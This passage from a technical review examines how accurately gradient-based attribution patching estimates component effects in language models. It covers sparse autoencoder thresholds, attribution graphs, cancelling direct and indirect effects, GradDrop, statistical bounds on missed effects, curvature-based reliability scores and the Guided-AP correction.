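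- the pre-activation of t changes by −A, which is exact in the frozen model;
- the activation of t changes by f(h − A) − f(h), where f is the activation function;
- the metric changes by roughly that amount times the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation of t.

The edge gives the first of these directly. It gives the second only if t stays active, and the third only if the rest of the network also responds linearly.

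If three inputs each contribute 0.4 to a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1, its pre-activation is 1.2, and the graph correctly attributes a third of it to each input. But removing any one input leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation falls from 1.2 to zero. The effects of the three separate removals add up to 3.6, three times the original activation. A feature with a threshold of zero would have the same edge weights but lose only 0.4 with each removal, so the edge weights don't show that this feature needs all three inputs.

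### Removing an active feature

The threshold plays no part when a researcher changes a feature's activation directly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write a model's activation x as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They hold ε fixed while they change a feature. If they recomputed it as the difference between x and the reconstruction, it would cancel the change and every gradient would be zero. With ε fixed, the chain rule gives

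∂M/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓM · vᵢ.

This is the component of the ordinary gradient at x along one direction. It does not involve the encoder, which contains the threshold. Removing an active feature means subtracting fᵢvᵢ from x, so the size of the change already includes the jump, and any error must come from the network after x.

Marks and colleagues checked these estimates in Pythia-70M, with sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which takes "does" rather than "do". For 30 inputs, they compared the estimated and exact effects of individual features and error terms at each token position. The plain gradient estimate was generally good but sometimes too low, mainly in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients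 was significantly more accurate, and they used it for the rest of their experiments.

Nanda found the same two weak spots in GPT-2 small when he patched whole layers. It is less obvious why they remain when the patch changes only one feature. The first MLP layer may be a weak spot because its sparse autoencoder has only about 5 features active at a time, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers, so a single feature makes up a much larger share of the output. This doesn't explain the early residual stream, where the number of active features is similar to that in some later layers. However, a change made there has to pass through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output.

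The near-perfect correlations that Zhang and Wang report for features in GPT-2 small come from the same kind of intervention. The mean absolute error was 0.00005 at layer 5 and 0.0007 at layer 9, and their second-order correction removed more than 80% of it at both layers. Their sparse autoencoders use JumpReLU, but they patch features and measure the effect on the model's output, so the test doesn't involve the threshold. They describe the encoder's nonlinearity as an additional source of curvature and leave it to future work. But their correction accounts only for curvature, so it could not recover the effect of a jump even if it ran through the encoder.

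### Switching on an inactive feature

A researcher can also switch a feature on by setting its activation to the value it has on another prompt. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature for plural nouns would be inactive on the first prompt and active on the second. The gradient along the feature's direction exists even when the feature is inactive, so multiplying it by the new activation gives a usable estimate of the effect of switching the feature on. The gradient with respect to the pre-activation would be zero while the feature is inactive.

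When there is only one prompt, first-order linear attributions estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. An inactive feature is already at zero, so its score is zero. This is the correct estimate for removing the feature, but it doesn't measure the effect of activating it.

Thresholds also matter when an intervention changes a feature through its inputs. To estimate the effect of an edge between two features, Marks and colleagues multiply the change in the earlier feature by the derivative of the later feature's activation and by the gradient of the metric. If the later feature is inactive on the original prompt, that derivative is zero, so the estimate is zero too. The accuracy they found for single features therefore doesn't apply to edges.

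### How often features switch

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how changing a single feature at one layer affects the features at the next. Most of the tests used public top-k sparse autoencoders for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The Pythia-70M autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token position.

Removing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of layers. Reducing the feature by 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When a removal changed the set, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations, on average. The activation of a typical feature that switched changed 6 to 10 times as much as its pre-activation.

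Li then compared two ways of predicting the new activations. Both use the gradient to estimate how every pre-activation changes. The standard method adds these changes to the features that were active before and leaves the rest at zero. The other method, which Li calls the margin graph, adds the changes to all the pre-activations and then selects the top k again. Both methods run the gradient through attention and normalisation, unlike the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

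The table gives the median error. Each error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Sparse autoencoders | Feature removed: standard | Feature removed: reselected | Feature halved: standard | Feature halved: reselected | Feature cut by 10%: standard | Feature cut by 10%: reselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
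| Pythia-70M, top-k | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, top-k | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), top-k | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last two rows are for the same model and layers. The standard method has an error of 0.794 with top-k features, which is only a little better than predicting no change, and 0.075 with ReLU features. The two sets of sparse autoencoders also differ in how long they were trained and how well they reconstruct the model's activations, but the size of the gap suggests that the jumps are responsible. ReLU features also cross zero often, in 69% of removals, but those that do account for only 5% of the squared change because they start from zero without a jump.

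Some of the top-k error is unavoidable for any method that leaves inactive features at zero. If the features that switch on account for 36% of the squared change, the relative error is at least √0.36, or 0.6, even if the method predicts every other feature perfectly. In the top-k pairs, their average share of the squared change was between 33% and 39%.

The median error for a 10% cut is small, but in at least three quarters of these cases no feature crosses its activation threshold. The median therefore describes a case in which the threshold doesn't matter, and errors could still be large in the remaining cases.

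Reselecting removes most of the error because it computes the top-k step exactly. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the attention and MLP layers in between, and Li removed nearly all of it by averaging the gradient along the patch before reselecting. Li also tried keeping every pre-activation but comparing each one with the old cutoff. Averaged over the three sizes of change, this reduced the error on the first pair in the table only to 0.516, compared with 0.033 for reselection. A fixed threshold isn't enough because top-k keeps a fixed number of features, so the cutoff moves when the pre-activations change.

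The advantage is smaller when a researcher removes many features at once. With all 16 active features in Pythia-70M removed together, the reselected prediction had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard prediction's 0.631.

Li didn't test a pair of JumpReLU sparse autoencoders. Their activations jump, as top-k activations do, but a feature can switch on or off only if its own pre-activation changes. Their error probably depends on how high the thresholds are compared with typical activations and on how many features have pre-activations close to their thresholds. The top-k figures therefore can't be used as the error rate for the JumpReLU transcoders used in most published attribution graphs.

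### Inhibited features are missing from the graph

Leaving out inactive features keeps an attribution graph manageable, because a large transcoder has tens of millions of features and only a few hundred are active at a token position. But the graph then omits features that may affect the model's answer by staying off.

Suppose a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 gets 1.6 from one input and −0.8 from another. Its pre-activation is 0.8, so it is inactive, and the graph omits both its node and the inhibiting edge. If a researcher removes the inhibiting feature, the pre-activation rises to 1.6 and the feature activates at the full 1.6, which the researcher could not have predicted from the graph.

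Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of its features promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress them. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the declining features stay off, which is part of why it answers. To explain why a model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept these features off, and the standard graph can't show that.

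Researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a real person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". Any feature that is active on one prompt is a candidate to add to the graph for the other. This works when the researcher already suspects what the model might have done instead, but it gives up some of the main advantage of attribution graphs, which is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Studying the transcoder's weights across many prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers often discard connections between features that are never active together, and these would include any connection that reliably keeps a feature off.

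Ameisen and colleagues also raise the possibility of looking for features that are only one ablation away from being active. Li's reselection is close to this for top-k sparse autoencoders. Of the features it predicted would switch on, 80% to 90% did, and it found 82% to 92% of those that switched on. Both the distance to the cutoff and the predicted change are necessary. When Li picked the inactive features closest to the cutoff without using the predicted change, only 43% of them switched on, even though Li supplied the correct number to pick. The features with the largest predicted increases almost never switched on, presumably because most of them started far below the cutoff.

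For a small number of ablations, though, rerunning the next layer to see which features turn on is faster than using the margin graph. For 48 interventions at one token position, this exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3.

Chance in training partly determines which features just miss the cutoff. Li trained several top-k sparse autoencoders on the same layers from different random starting points, then tried to reconstruct one autoencoder's graph from another's by writing each feature as a combination of the other autoencoder's features. This recovered 85% of the first graph's squared size when the second graph included all its features, but 47% when it included only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

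There is less evidence on transcoder features, and it comes from active features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The size of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature, which they computed by adding up all the paths between the two in the graph. The comparison ignores whether effects are positive or negative. It also can't include features that an ablation switches on, because each change is divided by the later feature's original activation, which is zero in those cases.

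### When a switch does not affect the output

A method that better predicts which features switch can still be worse at predicting the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M, held the sparse autoencoder's error term at its original value and ran the later layers. The task was again verb agreement, and the measure was the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Over 4,893 interventions, the mean absolute error was 0.146 for the standard prediction and 0.285 for the reselected one, which had been much more accurate for the features. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

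The reason is that a sparse autoencoder describes the model's activation but isn't part of the model. In the earlier top-k example, a pre-activation fell by 0.2 and one feature replaced another. If the two features have perpendicular directions, the reconstruction moves by √(1.2² + 1.1²), or about 1.6. The model's actual activation may have moved much less, in which case the error term must change to make up the difference. Li found that the features that switched produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change in activation, and that a change in the error term cancelled the excess. A prediction that updates the features but holds the error term fixed therefore exaggerates the effect.

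The same problem affects predictions that pass through features at an intermediate layer. Li predicted the features two layers later by first converting the predicted change at the middle layer into features and back. The error was 0.884 with the standard method and 0.999 with reselection. Following the gradient through both layers without that conversion reduced the error to 0.053. Li studied one small model and tested the output on a single task, but the mechanism should apply wherever features swap places near a cutoff.

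Transcoders are different because their features replace the MLP layers in the local replacement model. The error terms there are constants, so when a feature switches on, nothing cancels the jump in its activation, and the jump affects everything after it. The original network's MLP neurons may respond smoothly where the transcoder feature jumps. In that case, a calculation that correctly accounts for the jump would predict the replacement model's response well but the original network's badly.

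## Contributions that cancel

Saturation and thresholds cause errors because the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Even when the slopes are nearly right, a gradient estimate can miss an important component if it raises the metric by one route and lowers it by another. When these contributions nearly cancel, a small error in either can be as large as the difference between them. GradDrop, the second part of Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, reduces the chance of missing such components but needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

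### Direct and indirect effects

Whatever a component writes to the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. It stays in the stream until the end and changes the logits directly, and it also changes what later heads and MLP layers write. The direct effect is the change in the metric when a researcher patches the component but holds the outputs of all later layers at their original values. The indirect effect is the rest of the measured effect:

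Δ = Δ_direct + Δ_indirect.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation step, so the swap cannot affect any later layer. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. A neuron at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because the model computes its prediction from the final position and only attention heads in later layers can carry information there.

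A layer's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers often have opposite signs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model on factual prompts. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, although they had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. Late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, and many lowered it less once an attention layer that had been raising it was removed.

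Individual heads show the same pattern. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary text. They illustrate how they calculate self-repair with a head whose direct effect adds 0.5 to the correct logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

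Activation patching measures the total effect. When two large contributions nearly cancel, that total is small and the estimate should be small too, but it is hard to estimate a small total from two large parts.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the measured effect is +0.10. The direct route is nearly linear, so the gradient might estimate it almost perfectly. The indirect route goes through the attention and activation functions of later layers. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

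When the direct estimate is exact, the relative error in the total equals the relative error in the indirect part times |Δ_indirect| / |Δ|. Here that is 10% × 9, or 90%.

The error can also go the other way. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too small, at −0.81, the estimated total is 0.19, almost twice the true value. This overestimate does little harm to a researcher who patches the top candidates, but an estimate of 0.01 may keep the component off her list. That omission matters only if 0.10 is large compared with the effects of other components, as it might be among neurons.

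### GradDrop step by step

Kramár and colleagues break up the cancellation by removing some of the routes from the calculation. For a model with L layers, the procedure is:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations, as for the plain estimate.
2. Choose one layer and run a backward pass on the clean prompt with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. The gradient can still bypass the layer along the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value.
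3. Use the new gradients to recompute the estimate for every component.
4. Repeat this for each of the L layers, then add up the absolute values of each component's L estimates and divide by L − 1.

If Îₗ is a component's estimate with layer l dropped, its score is

(1 / (L − 1)) × Σₗ |Îₗ|.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer cuts off all its routes to the output, so the result is always zero. With this scaling, a component with only a direct effect keeps its original estimate, apart from the sign.

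Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect route runs through just one of them. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is

(10 × 0.01 + 1.00 + 0) / 11 = 0.10.

The score matches the measured effect only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score (34 × 0.01 + 1.00) / 35, or about 0.04. If the direct and indirect effects cancelled exactly and the gradient estimated both correctly, the component would score 0.09 in the 12-layer model, even though patching it would change nothing. GradDrop is designed to keep researchers from missing a component, and its score does not estimate the component's effect.

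GradDrop rarely makes a component much easier to miss. If only k later layers matter to a component's effect, dropping any other layer except the component's own leaves the estimate unchanged. The score is therefore at least (L − k − 1) / (L − 1) of the plain estimate's size, or 10/11 in the 12-layer example. Kramár and colleagues also argue that the score is unlikely to be much larger than the plain estimate unless there is a lot of cancellation between routes. In their experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

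GradDrop's L backward passes add to the compute needed for the plain estimate, but they can all use the same saved forward passes. Nanda counts each backward pass as two forward passes, so GradDrop adds the equivalent of 72 forward passes in a 36-layer model. Reusing intermediate results reduces the L backward passes to the equivalent of (L + 1) / 2, because dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients at later layers. The extra compute is trivial for someone who plans to patch thousands of components, but it may exceed the compute saved for someone who wants only the top few. Kramár and colleagues' summary of the compute needed on closely matched prompts gives the search for the very largest effects as much weight as longer searches. Adding GradDrop made the method look worse in that summary.

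### Evidence from three neurons

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was causing the false negatives by dividing the size of a component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A high ratio, such as the 10 in the worked example, means the indirect effect cancels most of the direct one.

They calculated this ratio for neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. The three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77.

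The two high ratios fit the explanation well. When the ratio is 12.2, the indirect effect must be either 11.2 or 13.2 times the size of the total, depending on whether the total has the same sign as the direct effect. An error of 8% or 9% in the indirect part would be enough to bring the estimated total to zero. When the ratio is 5.35, the error would have to be 16% or 23%.

The third ratio, 0, is not evidence for or against cancellation, because a neuron with no direct effect has nothing for its indirect effect to cancel. Kramár and colleagues point out that the ratio is meaningful only for components with a direct connection to the output, and that all others score 0 by definition.

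One possible explanation is that the neuron's indirect effects cancel each other. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over every route from a component to the output, each through a different set of later layers. Dropping a layer removes all the routes that pass through it, whether or not the component also has a direct effect.

Suppose a neuron in the 12-layer model has no direct effect, one route through layer 8 worth +1.00 and another through layer 10 worth −0.90, which the gradient again estimates as −0.99. The plain estimate is 0.01, while the true effect is 0.10. Dropping layer 8 gives −0.99, dropping layer 10 gives +1.00, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.01. The absolute values of these results add up to 2.08, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.19. That is high enough to keep the neuron from being overlooked,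 but almost twice its true effect. If the signs were kept, the −0.99 and +1.00 would nearly cancel again and the score would be 0.01.

GradDrop can't separate opposing contributions from two heads in the same layer, since dropping the layer removes both.

Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. It is also unclear how many neurons with high ratios the plain estimate ranked correctly, since a high ratio makes an estimate fragile but not necessarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues later found little benefit from GradDrop. They ranked the neurons of single layers in Gemma-2-9B with and without it, patched a limited number from the top of each list and kept the plain estimates for the rest. On the John and Mary task, the remaining relative error was 1.286% with GradDrop and 1.292% without it, and GradDrop took about a third longer. Gains were similarly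 small on factual completion and verb agreement. But finding two or three neurons that the plain estimate had missed would barely change an error summed over 14,336 neurons. There may also have been few to find, because in the main experiments patching the neurons with the largest plain estimates already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

### Why averaging over prompts reduces the benefit

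GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues explain that near-cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so a component that the estimate misses on one pair may stand out on others. They recommend GradDrop for studies of a single pair but not for averages over many.

Rushing and Nanda found that later components compensated for a head's removal by amounts that varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel on one token may therefore have a large total effect on another.

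Averaging over prompts can reduce the error even if the same near-cancellation occurs on every prompt, but only if the error changes sign between prompts. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect in the worked example by 10% on half the prompts and underestimates it by 10% on the other half, the estimates are 0.01 and 0.19, and their average is the correct 0.10.

### Signed and absolute averages

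Averaging over prompts can also hide a component, even when the estimate for each prompt is accurate. If a head raises the metric by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its average effect is zero. This cancellation happens between prompts, not between direct and indirect effects.

Kramár and colleagues measure it with a cancellation ratio,

1 − |Σ Δ| / Σ |Δ|,

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if the effects all have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4 give 0.57. They found that such cancellation was frequent in Pythia models on the John and Mary task, but they did not test how many components a signed average would miss.

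To avoid missing these components, researchers take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. The head in the example then scores 0.5. Taking absolute values doesn't correct an estimate of 0.01 on a single prompt, because the direct and indirect parts have already cancelled within that estimate.

Averaging absolute values loses the direction of the effect and stops random errors from cancelling. Suppose one component has no effect but its estimates alternate between +0.05 and −0.05, while another raises the metric by 0.04 on every prompt and has perfect estimates. The signed averages are 0 and 0.04, which rank the components correctly. The absolute averages are 0.05 and 0.04, so the component with no effect ranks first.

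Averaging absolute effects also measures something different from averaging signed ones. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average signed effect, which is zero for the head that raises and lowers the metric equally. A score of 0.5 for that head is a false positive under their definition, although the head clearly matters on every prompt. Neither average is much use for finding a component that matters on only a few prompts. A head that raises the metric by 1.2 for one name and does nothing on the other 119 prompts has an average effect of 0.01 by both measures. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name.

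Errors in the estimates may also add up instead of cancelling when signed estimates are summed over components. Zhang and colleagues averaged the estimates for attention heads in two Qwen models over many prompts and compared them with the average measured effects. The sum of the signed errors over all heads was 81% to 96% as large as the sum of the absolute errors, so most of the error left after averaging had the same sign.

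Researchers face the same choice when they combine scores from different token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task twice, once by the sum of signed scores over positions and once by the sum of absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data. Total cancellation may still be modest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 7% to 13% of the absolute total of EAP-IG scores cancelled across positions in five models.

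Absolute sums are also biased because they favour edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. When Haklay and colleagues replaced the absolute sum over positions with the largest absolute score at any position, the top 1% changed by 17.5%. Both comparisons are between sets of estimates, so they don't show which ranking is closer to the measured effects.

Whether to sum an edge's scores across positions depends on the intervention. If a researcher patches the edge at every position at once, the signed sum is the correct first-order estimate, because opposite effects at different positions would offset each other. If she can patch it at some positions and not others, she needs a separate score for each position. Haklay and colleagues built circuits from such separate scores, and on Greater-Than these circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but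 had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

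## Choosing which estimates to check

Corrections reduce the errors in gradient estimates but don't eliminate them. Patching measures a component's effect exactly, but patching every component would make the estimates unnecessary, so researchers have to choose a limited number to patch. Checking the largest estimates exposes false positives, but finding false negatives requires evidence about lower-ranked components. Researchers have tried to get this evidence by patching random groups of components, using curvature to flag doubtful estimates, and measuring the errors in a small sample.

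### Bounding the effects that a shortlist misses

Kramár and colleagues first patch the components with the largest estimates one at a time, which shows which of them really matter. They then patch random subsets of the remaining components. Each remaining component has the same probability q of joining the subset in a given run. The researcher replaces the activations of the whole subset together and records the total effect. Her estimate for component i is

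Δ̂ᵢ = (mean effect of the runs that include i) − (mean effect of the runs that leave it out).

If effects add up, the other components contribute equally to both means on average, so the expected difference between the means is the effect of i. The method saves compute because every run provides evidence about every component.

Real effects don't always add up. Write σᵢⱼ for the difference between the effect of patching i and j together and the sum of their separate effects. If all interactions are between pairs, the expected value of the estimate is

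Δᵢ + q Σⱼ σᵢⱼ.

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.5, and patching any one of 1,000 others along with it reduces the joint effect by 0.005. The interactions add up to −5, so the expected estimate is 0 with q = 0.1 and 0.45 with q = 0.01. Smaller subsets reduce the bias, but each component then appears in fewer runs.

The next step is to turn these estimates into a bound. For some threshold θ, the researcher tests the hypothesis that component i has an effect of at least θ. Most statistical tests start from the hypothesis that an effect is absent, but here she wants to reject the possibility that she missed a large one. Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal variance:

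t = (θ − |Δ̂ᵢ|) / s,

where s is the standard error of the difference between the means. A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. She tests every remaining component and looks for the smallest θ that all the tests reject at the 1% level. That value is a 99% upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. She doesn't have to adjust for the number of tests. If some component does have an effect of θ or more, the bound can fail only if the test for that particular component is wrong.

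For example, suppose 10,000 components remain, each with an effect of 0.001, and effects add up. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.003. The largest of the 10,000 estimates will be about 0.013 by chance, and the 99% bound will be about 0.02. This bound is 20 times the true effects, but it rules out a missed component with an effect of 0.1. Patching each component would take ten times as many runs. Removing the top components first helps because their large effects would otherwise add noise to every run.

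Kramár and colleagues tried the method on components outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair with one large false negative, the bound settled near that component's effect fairly early. On a distribution of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The method needs especially little compute for distributions, because each run can use a different prompt pair and the results average over prompts automatically. In this test, it took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

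The confidence level is reliable only if the estimates have little bias and the run results are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold when they inspected the data, and they suggest a bootstrap test as an alternative that may be more reliable but takes more compute. More runs would reduce the noise but not the bias from interactions, so the bound could be too low for a component whose effect shrinks when other components change too.

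### A score based on curvature

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that requires no patching. It divides the second-order term of the Taylor expansion by the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|.

A score of 0.1 means that allowing for curvature would change the estimate by 10%, and a score of 1 means that it would double or cancel the estimate. If the higher-order terms are small, R is close to the actual error as a fraction of the estimate.

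If they aren't small, the score R can be high when the estimate is accurate or low when it is poor. For example, when a patch lowers the difference between two attention scores from 6 to −2, the gradient estimate of the change in attention weight is about 45 times too small, and R is 4.0, so the warning is justified. For the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, the estimate is nearly right but R is still 3.0. When the difference rises from 0 to 6, the estimate is three times too large but R is zero, because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint. Like the curvature corrections, R misses a JumpReLU feature's jump.

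Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects bad estimates, defined as those with a relative error above 50%, on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

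These numbers imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is acceptable, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is wrong. The numbers are hard to reconcile, though. A yes-or-no flag with these rates would have an area of 0.79, so an area of 0.70 for the full score would mean that its exact values rank the estimates less accurately than the flag alone.

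Zhang and Wang also report areas above 0.97, which would make the score an excellent detector. They divided components into quartiles, once by the size of the activation change and once by the measured effect, and found these areas in the upper three quartiles of both groupings in every model they evaluated. They don't state which error cut-off they used or how many bad estimates each quartile contained. A small absolute error is a large relative error when the effect is tiny, so most of the bad estimates may be in the lowest quartile. The areas for the other quartiles could then be based on very few bad estimates.

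Another problem with dividing components by measured effect is that a researcher can't tell which quartile a component is in until she has patched it. Dividing them by the size of the activation change is more useful because she knows that size before patching. Without the missing details, though, 0.70 is the safer guide to how well the score works on a whole set of components.

The high areas under the curve also don't support Zhang and Wang's claim that the score needs no tuning for each model. The area doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can't show that one threshold suits every model. In a second test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, compared with 40% in the first.

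### Correcting only the flagged components

Zhang and Wang use head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small as an example of what the score can detect. On the John and Mary task, the plain estimate ranks this head 27th instead of seventh. The head's score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3, so it is correctly marked as doubtful. But the score understates the error, which is actually 3.4 times the estimate.

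Zhang and Wang recommend estimating all the effects first, then adding the second-order term only to those with high scores. In GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, correcting only the heads with scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the gain from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

A threshold of 0.3 helped much less in three other models. It flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it flagged 15%, for a reduction of 24%, and in Gemma-2-2B it flagged 19%, for a reduction of 30%. Correcting every attention head in the same models reduced the median error by 72% to 90%. Correcting a few very bad estimates barely changes the median, but it can greatly reduce the average error on the five most important heads, which is the measure used for the GPT-2 result.

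The larger problem is that calculating R for a component requires ½ δᵀHδ, which is the correction itself. Once a researcher has that number, she can add it to the estimate with negligible extra compute. The 28% figure therefore seems to exclude the compute used to score the other components. Selection could save compute if the next step were more computationally demanding, such as a five-step correction.

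The flagged components can also be patched exactly, but computing a separate score for each component may take longer than patching it. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches. A single joint product for all components would be much faster, but each component's score would then include its interactions with the others. For a typical head in Qwen3-8B on the John and Mary task, the interactions with the model's other 1,151 heads had a combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) 77 times that of the head's own curvature. A score from a joint product could therefore mostly reflect interactions that don't affect the result of patching one head.

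A ratio is also a poor way to find important components. If the estimate is 0.0001 and the second-order term is 0.0005, the ratio is 5, but both numbers are too small to matter. For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at bounds on the absolute error instead.

### A shift learned from one prompt

Measuring a component's effect exactly also reveals the error in its estimate. Zhang and colleagues use these errors to correct the estimates for components they haven't measured. Their method, Guided-AP, depends on three patterns in the errors. A few components account for most of the error; in their GPT-2 example, four account for 80% of it. Errors within a prompt often have the same sign. And a component's errors tend to recur on other prompts for the same task.

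In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. Each case is one layer on one prompt.

The single-prompt version covers all the MLP neurons in one layer and allows 256 exact measurements. The researcher sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each. This pilot sample gives her 64 errors, each equal to the measured effect minus the estimate. She uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample, then adds the median pilot error to the estimate for every neuron she hasn't measured.

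The median is the constant shift that minimises the total absolute error on the sample, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.144. Adding 0.144 to every estimate would make four of the five worse. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

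A pilot sample uses measurements that could have replaced the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues write the net reduction in total error as

H − E − C,

where H is the gain from the best possible shift, E is the loss from having to estimate that shift from a sample, and C is the extra error that the pilot measurements would have removed if the researcher had spent them on the largest estimates. The method helps when the unmeasured errors mostly share a sign, which makes H large, and cluster tightly, which keeps E small. In Gemma-2-9B, the sampled median achieved 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit.

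The table shows the reduction in mean absolute error relative to a baseline with the same running time, which patched the largest estimates and left the others uncorrected.

| Model | John and Mary task (%) | Factual completion (%) | Verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.7 |

For Gemma-2-9B, these averages cover 100 prompts per task, and Guided-AP had the lower error on 96 to 98 of them. But the errors were already small without it. On 30 of the John and Mary prompts, the relative error was 1.47% for the plain estimate, 1.29% after patching the largest estimates and 0.95% with Guided-AP. Patching the largest estimates and Guided-AP both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP therefore helps researchers who want accurate effect sizes for a whole layer, but adds little for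 those who only want to find the most important neurons.

Even numerical precision matters at this scale. When Zhang and colleagues computed the effects with a higher-precision output step and rescored the same Gemma estimates against them, the improvement fell from 17–26% to 10–23%.

The same comparison supports the argument that derivative-based corrections can take more compute than measurement. Patching the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds per layer. Applying a second-order correction to 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds and left a slightly higher error, 1.32%. Integrated gradients with four points took 73.8 seconds and gave a similar result. Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds.

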